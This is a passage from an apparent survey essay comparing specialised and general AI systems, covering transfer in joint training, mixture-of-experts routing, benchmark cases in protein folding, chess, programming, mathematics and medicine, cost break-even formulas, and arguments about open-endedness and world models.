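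On tasks that the broad training had included, the fine-tuned models did better overall than the single-task models. In ordinary simulated conditions, they were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks, clearly worse on one and not clearly different on the other twelve. When conditions differed from those in training, they were clearly better on 10 of 16. The task they did clearly worse on in ordinary conditions was turning a cup upside down, where the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 runs.

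The reduction in data needed was larger. On five difficult simulated tasks that were new to the broad model, fine-tuning it took less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a model trained from scratch. In a test where real robots set a breakfast table, the single-task model never finished the job even with all the demonstrations, and a fine-tuned model did better with 15% of them.

The broad model had no such advantage without fine-tuning. Overall, it was about as good as the single-task models in simulation and worse on real robots in ordinary conditions, though a data-processing error that the team discovered only after the trials may have lowered its results. The best robot models were therefore trained broadly, then fine-tuned for one task each. This is good evidence for broad training, but it provides no evidence that users should receive a broad system.

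Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, report a similar result for robot navigation. They trained a world model to predict the next camera view after a movement and used it to plan routes. The model planned more accurate routes when trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings plus 50 billion of text, captioned images or video than when trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. Plain video helped most. In another test, with 200 billion tokens in total, making navigation more than 1% of the data brought almost no further gain. LeCun co-wrote both this paper and the case for specialisation by Goldfeder and colleagues. The result fits their view that systems should learn generic knowledge before they adapt to a task. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that a system gains more by concentrating on a narrower task, at least if that means narrower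 training.

### Text, pictures and sound

Text, pictures and sound have less in common than two languages do, so they might be expected to compete more. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including speech, images, computer code and molecules written as strings of symbols. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds, $i$ and $j$, they proposed

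$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i+L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

The first term is the average loss of two separate models, each as large as the joint one. $C_{ij}$ is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent competition, which shrinks as the model gets more parameters $N$ and more data $D_i+D_j$. Joint training is better than separate training once $C_{ij}$ exceeds the sum of those two terms.

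For speech and text, the formula predicted that a joint model would start to outperform separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained joint models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the largest did better than the separate models, as predicted. This was a real test of the formula, but it covered only one pair of data types.

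Tong and colleagues found little competition between text and images in a much smaller model, which used 1.5 billion parameters for each token. Adding video to the training text slightly improved text prediction on a standard test, though every mixture did a little worse than text alone on a less typical collection of notes. Captioned images did more harm than video, perhaps because captions are unlike ordinary prose. Text improved image generation, but images did little for text.

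The competition seen in 2023 is probably missing here partly because the network has specialisation built in. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate weights in part of every layer. When they used shared weights there instead, the model predicted text less well. Its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 15.93 rather than 15.13.

Training on broader data also improved a fairly narrow skill, answering questions about pictures. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of such questions. Other models got 20 billion tokens of questions and 80 billion of video, captioned images or text, and all of them did better. The other data may have helped partly because it added more variety than more questions of the same type would have.

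Some tasks require a system to combine two kinds of data, which the faces and objects experiment did not test. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) built such a task from pictures and recordings of digits. One of the answers was the last digit of the sum of a pictured digit and a spoken one, so neither input was useful alone. Adding unpaired pictures or recordings never improved this answer. Adding pairs did, but only after the network had trained on roughly 2,900 different pairs. When the network trained on all the pairs first and unpaired data afterward, it learned to combine the digits and then forgot how.

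This is a clear but limited case for integration. Two specialists could each read a digit and a program could add the results, but only if someone knew that the rule was addition. When nobody knows how two sources of information fit together, a system has to learn the relationship from examples that contain both.

### What do the experts in a mixture specialise in?

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer normally has a block of weights that it applies to every token. In a mixture of experts, many smaller or similar blocks, the experts, replace this one. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common version, in which each token goes to the experts with the highest scores:

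1. A small set of weights called the router takes the token's current internal description and gives every expert a score.
2. The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores.
3. Only those experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, with more weight for higher scores, and passes the result to the next layer, which may have its own router and experts.

Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2. Only the first two experts process the token. If the layer rescales their scores to add up to 1, their outputs are weighted 62.5% and 37.5%.

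The router and the experts learn together, without developers assigning subjects to the experts. Training usually includes a penalty that stops the router from sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. Tokens that would pull the same weights in opposite directions can end up with different experts, which reduces conflict.

The resulting division of labour rarely follows subject areas. In 2024 Albert Jiang and colleagues checked which experts in Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, handled text from sources such as scientific papers and computer code. They found little systematic difference between sources, and routing seemed to follow syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the analysis on a newer model, where a few experts strongly favoured code or scientific papers. But it warns against generalising from individual experts, and considers the possibility that one expert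 covers several unrelated and very narrow subjects.

Other studies have looked inside OLMoE, a small open model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts in its late layers do small, precise jobs, such as closing a bracket in the typesetting language LaTeX. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds specialisation by subject among the individual units within an expert. The sets of units it identified for different subjects overlapped by only 24%. The overlap rose to 48% when the comparison included only tokens that all the subjects used, so differences in vocabulary explain only part of the division. The same token can activate different units in a legal text and a medical one, even within an expert that serves both.

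Experts do specialise along broader lines when the data differ more. Tong and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on text and images, with 256 experts per layer and 16 active for each token. Most experts came to handle mainly text, and later layers had more experts for images or for both. The model used largely the same experts for two different tasks, describing images and generating them.

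### "Internally recovers specialization"

Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception to their prediction about proteins and laundry for a system that "internally recovers specialization" through routing, modules or dedicated submodels.

This exception is a large concession, because if ordinary training often produces internal specialists, one broad model may often match separate ones. The joint face and object network developed partly separate systems without a router, and the mixture of Tong and colleagues separated text from images without instructions. The exception also makes the prediction hard to test, because whenever a broad model matches a specialist, a supporter can answer that the broad model must have specialised internally. Testing that answer would require measuring the specialisation independently, as Dobs and colleagues did by switching off units.

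Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend that engineers design how specialists work together. Tong and colleagues compared a network that learned how to divide its work with one designed to use separate weights for text and images throughout. With the same training computation, the learned design was better at both text prediction and image generation. Both designs were single networks, so this is only indirect evidence about separate systems. The learned design also stores many more parameters for the same computation, which may account for some of its advantage.

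The remaining case for separate systems is mostly practical. Tong and colleagues' mixture used 1.5 billion parameters for each token but had to store 13.5 billion, which is wasteful for someone who needs only one task. Further training a combined model on one task can worsen its performance on another, whereas a developer can replace a separate translator without retesting the payroll software. Separate models may also perform better when capacity is limited and each task has plenty of data, as some of the language results suggest. None of these experiments combined tasks as different as proteins and laundry, so they do not test the paper's best-known prediction.

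### Do abilities rise together across models?

Models that do well on one test generally do well on others, as we would expect if learning one task usually helped with the rest. In 2023 David Ilić analysed two public leaderboards, one with 1,232 language models and the other with 88. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores, far more than *g* typically accounts for in people's scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who studied 29 models on 27 tasks that year, found three factors rather than one, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

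In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found one dominant dimension in the scores of newer models. It also found a second dimension, on which models scored high if they were good at long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at mathematics and images. Epoch called this "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, which scored high on it.

A common factor does not show that abilities help each other. Suppose practice in coding does not help with law, or the reverse. A small company gives its model 10 units of training in each, and a large company gives its model 100 in each. The large company's model will be better at both, and across many such companies the two scores will be correlated. Real developers with bigger budgets train larger models on more data of almost every kind. Leaderboards also list many variants of the same few models, and these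 variants share the strengths of the model they came from. As in Thomson's explanation of *g*, the correlations can be real without a general ability causing them.

Separating transfer from budget requires comparing models that differ in the mix of their training data but not in size or total data. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) attempts this by adjusting statistically for size and total data. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, models whose training left out code improved more slowly with additional data. So did models whose training left out mathematics, which suggests that mathematics helps with coding. The robot and picture experiments are stronger evidence of transfer than any leaderboard, because the researchers chose the training data themselves and kept the model design the same.

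## Where have specialised systems beaten general ones, at what cost, and where has the order reversed?

In the joint-training experiments, one team usually built all the networks and could keep their size and data similar. Finished products are harder to compare because a specialised system and a general one usually differ in age, size and computing power, and the maker of one often ran the test.

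### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what it does. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbone of a typical protein to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms, as John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021.

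AlphaFold 2's designers built knowledge of proteins into each step. The system starts by lining up the protein's sequence with those of related proteins from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes too, so positions that change together are probably close. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and repeatedly makes the entries consistent, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final part turns the table into coordinates. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, far less computing than it takes to train a leading chat model.

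Most of AlphaFold's serious rivals are also specialists, and many use it. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, reports that the large majority of methods in the 2024 round, CASP16, used some version of AlphaFold, and that the best groups did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes the folding of single domains, the parts of a protein that fold independently, as nearly solved. In 2026, Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* named three newer open models, all specialists, that beat AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests. Tamarind runs such models for customers, so it has an interest in the result.

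General chat models are far worse than specialised systems at predicting protein structure. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models to write out the coordinates of up to 180 proteins without using tools. They scored the answers by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and usually exceeds 0.5 when the overall fold is right. The four models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224, while chains generated by a random walk averaged 0.138 to 0.149.

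Two teams have instead taught a language model to predict protein structures, with help from specialist parts. In Calpha, a specialist encoder feeds each protein into the general model Qwen3.5-9B, and a specialist folding network turns Qwen's internal states into coordinates. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) also used a protein encoder but read the coordinates out of the language model with a single simple layer. They froze the model's original weights and trained about 700 million additional ones.

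| System | Kind | TM-score, 334 FoldBench proteins | TM-score, 155 CASP16 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE, with related sequences | Specialist | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| ESMFold | Specialist | 0.869 | 0.762 |
| RumiFold | Language model with protein encoder | 0.840 | 0.714 |
| Calpha | Language model with encoder and folding network | 0.808 | 0.635 |

Lu and colleagues scored RumiFold, and Liu and colleagues scored the other three. RumiFold does about as well as small dedicated models, though one, SimpleFold, did better on two older test sets. The best specialist is still well ahead of both language models. Much of its lead comes from the related sequences. Without them, OpenDDE's FoldBench score falls from 0.938 to 0.438.

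Unlike a pure folding program, RumiFold also answers questions about what a protein does. It scored 0.683 on a scale up to 1 when predicting standard function labels, narrowly beating the best published specialist, which scored 0.666. A matched model that had never learned to fold proteins scored 0.638, so learning to fold seems to have helped RumiFold with this other task. In Calpha, by contrast, Qwen's accuracy on 350 general-knowledge questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3% after protein training.

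### Chess

The gap in chess is larger. Stockfish, a free engine, can examine millions of positions a second and uses a small neural network to estimate how good each one is. Engine rating lists put it above 3,600 points, while Magnus Carlsen's peak human rating was 2,882. The two scales don't match exactly, but a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1%.

In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general models. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Carlsen, who was commentating, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200 and Grok 4 at about 800, which are typical of casual players. Kimi K2 lost its match because it kept proposing illegal moves. Greater computing power can't explain why the specialised engine Stockfish plays better than these models, because Stockfish runs on a phone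 and they need data centres.

The design of language models is not the main obstacle to playing chess well. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from ten million chess games, each rated by the chess engine Stockfish. The model had the same basic design as a chat model but was trained only on chess. Without searching ahead, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, where ratings run higher than official ones.

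### Programming contests

In programming, a general model overtook a specialist within months. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's report on its own systems, compares three of them. The general model o1 learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful answers, to reason at length before answering. OpenAI then made o1-ioi, a version for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), by training o1 further on programming problems and adding a procedure for choosing answers:

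1. Engineers split each contest problem into its subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. The system ran the candidates on 256 test inputs that the model had generated, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs.
3. It ranked the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, up to the limit of 50 per problem.

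The specialisation helped. On the contest website Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1,673, and the full o1-ioi system reached 2,214. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, below the roughly 360 needed for gold. Picking 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average.

Then OpenAI tried an early version of its next general model, o3, on the same olympiad problems. With the same limit on submissions, it scored 395.64, enough for gold. Nobody split the problems into parts for it, and it wrote only about 1,000 programs per problem. The engineers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had also developed its own way of checking its programs. It often wrote a second program that was simple but slow, and compared the results with those of the faster one. On Codeforces, it reached a rating of 2,724.

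The comparison shows how quickly a specialist can become outdated. o1-ioi beat the general model it came from by more than 500 points, then lost to the next general model, o3, by about as much. But this wasn't a controlled test of breadth, because OpenAI ran both sides, tested o3 after the event and had given it more training, some of it on newer data. o3 is also "general" in what it offers users, which doesn't mean it had little practice at programming.

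The hand-built approach is still useful. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-medal-level result on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a freely available general model. The method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups. The researchers work at NVIDIA, which sells the chips needed to generate programs on this scale. OpenAI said that for the same contest it used general reasoning models not trained for the olympiad, and that they would have placed sixth among the human contestants.

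### Olympiad mathematics

The same reversal happened in mathematics a year later, though less clearly. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggested points and lines to add, with a program that deduced the consequences. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of the others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. People also had to translate the problems into Lean.

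In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own. The problems differed from those of 2024, and neither company said how much computing it had used. Google had given Deep Think a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems, so its entry was partly specialised.

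Two specialised systems that write proofs in Lean, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, also proved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, although Seed-Prover finished its fifth after the contest. General models had caught up with them on score, but a computer can check a Lean proof, so there is no need to hire medallists to grade it.

### Medicine

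Medical comparisons conflict, and the most prominent involve OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. By the company's estimate, about 40% of physicians use it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's clinical assistant. The same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

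| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which side won | General models | OpenEvidence |
| Source of the doctors' questions | A hospital version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who judged the answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| How they judged | Scored each answer separately | Chose between two answers in their own specialty |

Each study used questions that doctors had originally put to one kind of system, and that kind won. Doctors may take different questions to different tools, so each test may have favoured the kind of system its questions came from. Adam Rodman, a physician who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a difficult case to a general model.

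Both studies have other weaknesses. Oermann and colleagues also used two standard question sets, with AI models judging the answers, and peer reviewers worried that the general models had been trained on those questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest because the researchers had asked for access to its software for a system of their own. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

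OpenEvidence collected the data and ran the survey for Feng and colleagues. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 finished the survey. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 25 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost, Claude and Gemini won about as many as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost 21 points more than it won. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. However, the judges did not know which system had written which answer, and OpenEvidence also led by 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI created. Both facts make a real advantage plausible, at least for quick questions at work.

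A third comparison, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested ten systems on Chinese-language material and ranked two medical ones first and second. Baichuan-M4 scored 0.563, OpenEvidence 0.449 and the best general model, Kimi K3, 0.446. Only Baichuan-M4's lead is large enough to matter. The scoring also rewarded answers that named a supporting source, which a clinical assistant is more likely than a general model to do unprompted.

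Specialised medical language models without a large product around them have lost ground to general ones. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reported that clinical models with 345 million parameters substantially outperformed much larger general models given only a few examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) still found medical models ahead of general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on every reasoning test. But *BRIDGE* (2025) found most medical models behind their general counterparts, partly because developers had built them on outdated general models. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports similar results, except for Google's MedGemma-27B, but cautions that differences in the models' size and age prevent any conclusion about medical training itself. As with o1-ioi, specialised training can improve a model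 and still leave it behind a newer general one.

### Which specialists last?

The cases support only part of the natural conclusion that specialised systems last where the data have a special form or where a computer can calculate exactly how good an answer is, and that general models win where people state the task in words.

The special form of the data seems to matter. Protein coordinates and chess positions make up little of the text that chat models learn from, and reasoning in sentences is a slow way to handle either. Stockfish can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a short paragraph. Medical images also fit this pattern. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Google's developers report that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images.

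However, general models caught up with specialised ones in two fields where success can be measured exactly. In contest programming, a program either passes its tests or fails, and in formal mathematics, Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Developers of general models can use the same measures as training rewards. Chess has an exact measure too, but AI companies have much less reason to train their models on chess than on programming, which customers pay for.

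Specialised systems can also beat general models on language tasks, if Feng and colleagues are right about OpenEvidence. They attribute its lead to engineering and customisation, and its largest margin was on the quality of its sources. A company can add all of these to any good language model, so the lead would show an advantage of specialised services but give little support for narrow training.

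Within a single field, whether a specialised or a general model does better can depend on the type of question. *PsychiatryBench* reports that MedGemma, a medical model, averaged 78.5% on psychiatric tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at sorting cases into specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on planning a patient's care, where the best general models exceeded 96%.

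### The bitter lesson

Sutton's bitter lesson, that computing power tends to beat built-in knowledge, could explain several of these reversals. In his 2019 essay of that name, he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power. His examples included chess, where deep search defeated Kasparov in 1997 while many researchers were trying to encode how people understand the game. OpenAI's move from o1-ioi to o3 fits his account closely, because more training replaced a procedure that engineers had designed.

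Goldfeder and colleagues point out that a system that needs less knowledge of a field may still need to focus on it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess only from games against itself, and in 2018 it beat an older version of Stockfish by 155 wins to 6 in 1,000 games. The same algorithm also mastered Go and shogi, so it contained little chess knowledge, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

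Protein folding has begun to move the same way. *SimpleFold* (2025) describes a folding model made of ordinary transformer blocks, without AlphaFold 2's table of pairs or its consistency step. The model is competitive on standard tests and improves with scale. It still works only on proteins, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict. Built-in knowledge still has some use, though. ESMFold, which keeps a table of pairs, beat the largest SimpleFold on two of the three test sets that Liu and colleagues used.

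In two protein-folding comparisons where knowledge mattered less, focus still helped, but usually gave about as small an advantage as it did over the network that learned faces and objects together. Lu and colleagues trained one version of RumiFold only to fold, and it scored 0.846 on FoldBench, against 0.840 for the version that was also trained for conversation. Liu and colleagues compared Calpha with a system that sends the same encoder's features straight to the folding network, and the direct system scored 0.822 against Calpha's 0.808. On long CASP16 chains the difference grew to 0.16, but the two systems had also received different training.

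RumiFold is probably the closest test so far of the claim that one AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. It folds proteins and answers questions in English, and loses almost nothing by doing both. A supporter of the claim could answer that RumiFold contains a specialist encoder and that a small set of its internal parts does most of the folding, which would fit the exception Goldfeder and colleagues allow for internal specialisation. Language training also seems to have helped RumiFold fold proteins. Lu and colleagues found that, at least with the original weights frozen, it folded better when they started from a trained language model than from scrambled or random weights.

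### How many tasks pay for a general model?

Even if a specialist is slightly better, training one for every task may be too expensive. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument against how many readers understood Drexler's proposal for Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which was that developers would train a new system from scratch for each task. In the post's hypothetical example, automating any one task separately costs \$1 trillion, but developers could instead spend \$999 billion on a general model and then \$1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs \$1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost \$10 trillion separately and only \$1.009 trillion with the shared model.

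The saving is this large because the example makes a general model cost about as much as a single specialist. To see what happens otherwise, let $F$ be the cost of the shared model, $a$ the cost of adapting it to one task and $S$ the cost of building one specialist from scratch. For $N$ tasks, the general route is cheaper when $F + aN < SN$, which means

$$N > \frac{F}{S-a}$$

With $F=100$, $S=10$ and $a=2$, the break-even point is 12.5 tasks. Twelve tasks cost 124 with the shared model and 120 with separate models, while thirteen cost 126 and 130. If adapting the shared model to a task costs as much as building a separate one, the shared model always costs more overall.

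AlphaFold's cost, $S$, was small compared with the cost of a frontier model, $F$, so nobody would have built a frontier model just to fold proteins. But developers often don't have to pay $F$. Alibaba had already trained Qwen and released its weights, and Lu and colleagues needed about three weeks on eight chips to teach it folding and the basics of protein function. They only had to compare the cost of that training, $a$, with $S$.

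Training is also only part of the cost. A large model usually needs more computation for each answer than a small one, and this adds up with use. Suppose each task comes up $Q$ million times, and the general model costs $d$ more than a specialist per million uses. The break-even point becomes

$$N > \frac{F}{S-a-dQ}$$

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. With the same figures as before and $d=1$, heavy use removes the advantage of the general model:

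| Uses per task (millions) | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 8 or more | The general model never pays |

At eight million uses, the extra cost of running a general model equals what sharing saved on each task. This favours specialists for jobs like filtering spam, which a system may do billions of times, and general models for the many jobs that come up rarely.

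The 2023 post suggests that the two savings can be combined by adapting the general model to a task and then compressing it as far as the task allows. Suppose adapting and compressing together cost 4 per task, and the compressed model costs the same to run as a specialist. This approach then costs less than training separate specialists above $100/(10-4)$, or about 17 tasks, however heavy the use. It costs less than running the large model once a task comes up more than two million times. Heavy use therefore favours specialised systems again, though not necessarily ones trained from scratch.

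### Small and distilled models

Running costs differ widely in practice. MedGemma's developers report a 500-fold difference in computational cost between their 4-billion-parameter model and the most expensive model they compared it with. They made MedGemma by training Google's general Gemma 3 further on medical material, and it scores only slightly lower than Gemma 3 on general tests. In 2025, Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and argued that small models should do most of the routine work in AI agents. Google and NVIDIA both develop small models, so independent measurements would be more convincing, but small models are clearly cheaper to run.

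For a fixed, narrow job, a model can be smaller still. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a 0.1-billion-parameter model that sorted patients' requests better than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model seventy times its size. The comparison was unequal, as the paper acknowledges, because only the small model had trained on the hospital's own data. That may not matter to a hospital that has such data and wants to sort requests correctly and cheaply. *GastroGPT* reports a similar win for a model customised for gastroenterology, which experts rated at 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4. However, GastroGPT's developers ran the test themselves on only ten simulated cases, and the general models have since had several successors.

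Distillation is a common way to make a small model good at something hard. Developers train the small model to reproduce a large model's answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, including R1's outputs. DeepSeek reported that one with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model.

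DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without the large model's help, applying reinforcement learning directly, much as it had with R1. This model solved 47% of the contest problems, while one of the same size that learned from R1's answers solved 72.6%. Because the better model depended on R1, its real cost includes the cost of training R1.

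## Do open-ended tasks need a general system?

Nearly all the comparisons so far began with a question somebody had already chosen, such as the shape of a protein or the proof of a theorem. Predicting a protein's shape is a bounded task, because its input and output have a fixed form and researchers can check the prediction against a laboratory measurement. Choosing which mechanism of a disease to study is open-ended. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall traced many ulcers to a bacterium, although most experts thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. A system built to find better ways to reduce acid could have done that job very well, but its tasks would not have included looking for a bacterium.

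### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness as a property of what a system produces, as judged by an observer. The observer sees a series of items, such as aircraft designs, and learns from them to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable:

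$$\text{Novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]\ \text{ whenever } t<t'<T$$

In an open-ended series, there is always a less predictable item further ahead, and seeing more of the series always makes a given later item easier to predict. A television that shows only static stops being novel once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels can't be learned, because past channels don't help to predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer, since designs that an engineering student keeps finding surprising and learning from would mean nothing to a mouse.

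By this definition, a narrow system can be open-ended. As AlphaGo trained, it found strategies that surprised professional Go players. People improved by studying these strategies, but they still lost to new ones that AlphaGo went on to find. Its task was still bounded, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Hughes and colleagues also argued that the foundation models of 2024, which had learned from large fixed datasets, were broad but not open-ended. A system can therefore have either breadth or open-endedness without the other.

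They do see a limit to what a system like AlphaGo can discover. It may keep making discoveries within Go for a long time, but playing against itself can't lead to science or technology that combines ideas from distant fields. Novelty can also run out. AdA, an agent that learned games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, showed little that was new after about a month of training, because the tasks were not varied enough and its network was too small.

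### Can any fact matter?

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that general reasoning is not done by modules because anything a person knows might be relevant to it. This is also an argument for general systems. Fodor explained that a module is fast because it ignores most of what a person knows. For example, two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Reasoning can draw on any knowledge, and even botany could bear on astronomy if someone found the connection. Fodor called this property isotropy. He added that people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe. A sealed module can't reason in either of these ways because it has access only to its own information.

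The ulcer case fits his description. The key fact came from stomach tissue examined under a microscope, and a module for acid chemistry would never have received it.

Fodor's argument counts against modules that can't use outside information, but not against specialists that can query one another or search a shared library. Any system, including a general one, has to guess which few facts matter, whether it then looks them up in its own memory or queries a specialist. A million known facts form about 500 billion pairs, and no person or machine checks them all for a connection. Fodor took this difficulty as a reason to doubt that psychologists would ever explain reasoning.

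Drexler starts from a contrary observation, that knowledge falls into clusters. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day, and the person who coordinates them in a chemical company needs only a small part of what each specialist knows. Fodor was writing about what could be relevant, and Drexler about what usually is. The usual case probably matters more for running a chemical plant, but finding the cause of ulcers depended on an unusual connection.

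### A theorem about world models

The other argument for generality is a mathematical proof. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. Such an agent therefore can't rely only on looking at the world as it acts, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 was enough for intelligent behaviour.

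The term "world model" covers a variety of things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it for a set of estimated probabilities. For any state of the environment, action and possible next state, $p$ is the true probability that the action leads there, and $\hat p$ is the estimate. They make these assumptions:

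- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions to choose from.
- The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.
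- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance that any agent could have.

Under these assumptions, someone who knows only what the agent would do for each goal can work out every probability to within

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which option it chooses. Suppose a worn switch turns on a lamp 70% of the time. The agent will press it ten times, but first it must choose a door. If it goes left, it succeeds when the lamp comes on at most $r$ times, and if it goes right, it succeeds when the lamp comes on more than $r$ times. A researcher asks which door it would choose for each value of $r$. At $r=6$ a perfect agent goes right, which gives it a 65% chance of success. At $r=7$ it goes left, for a 62% chance. The researcher can conclude from this change that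 the switch works between about 65% and 74% of the time, without watching the lamp or looking inside the agent. With 100 presses, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

A less competent agent may change doors at the wrong point, so its choices reveal less. The formula gives these limits when the true probability is 0.5:

| Longest goals ($n$ sub-goals) | Chance of success, relative to the best possible | Largest possible error |
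|---|---|---|
| 2 | At least 90% | 0.75 |
| 101 | At least 90% | 0.07 |
| 101 | At least 10% | 0.22 |
| 901 | At least 10% | 0.07 |

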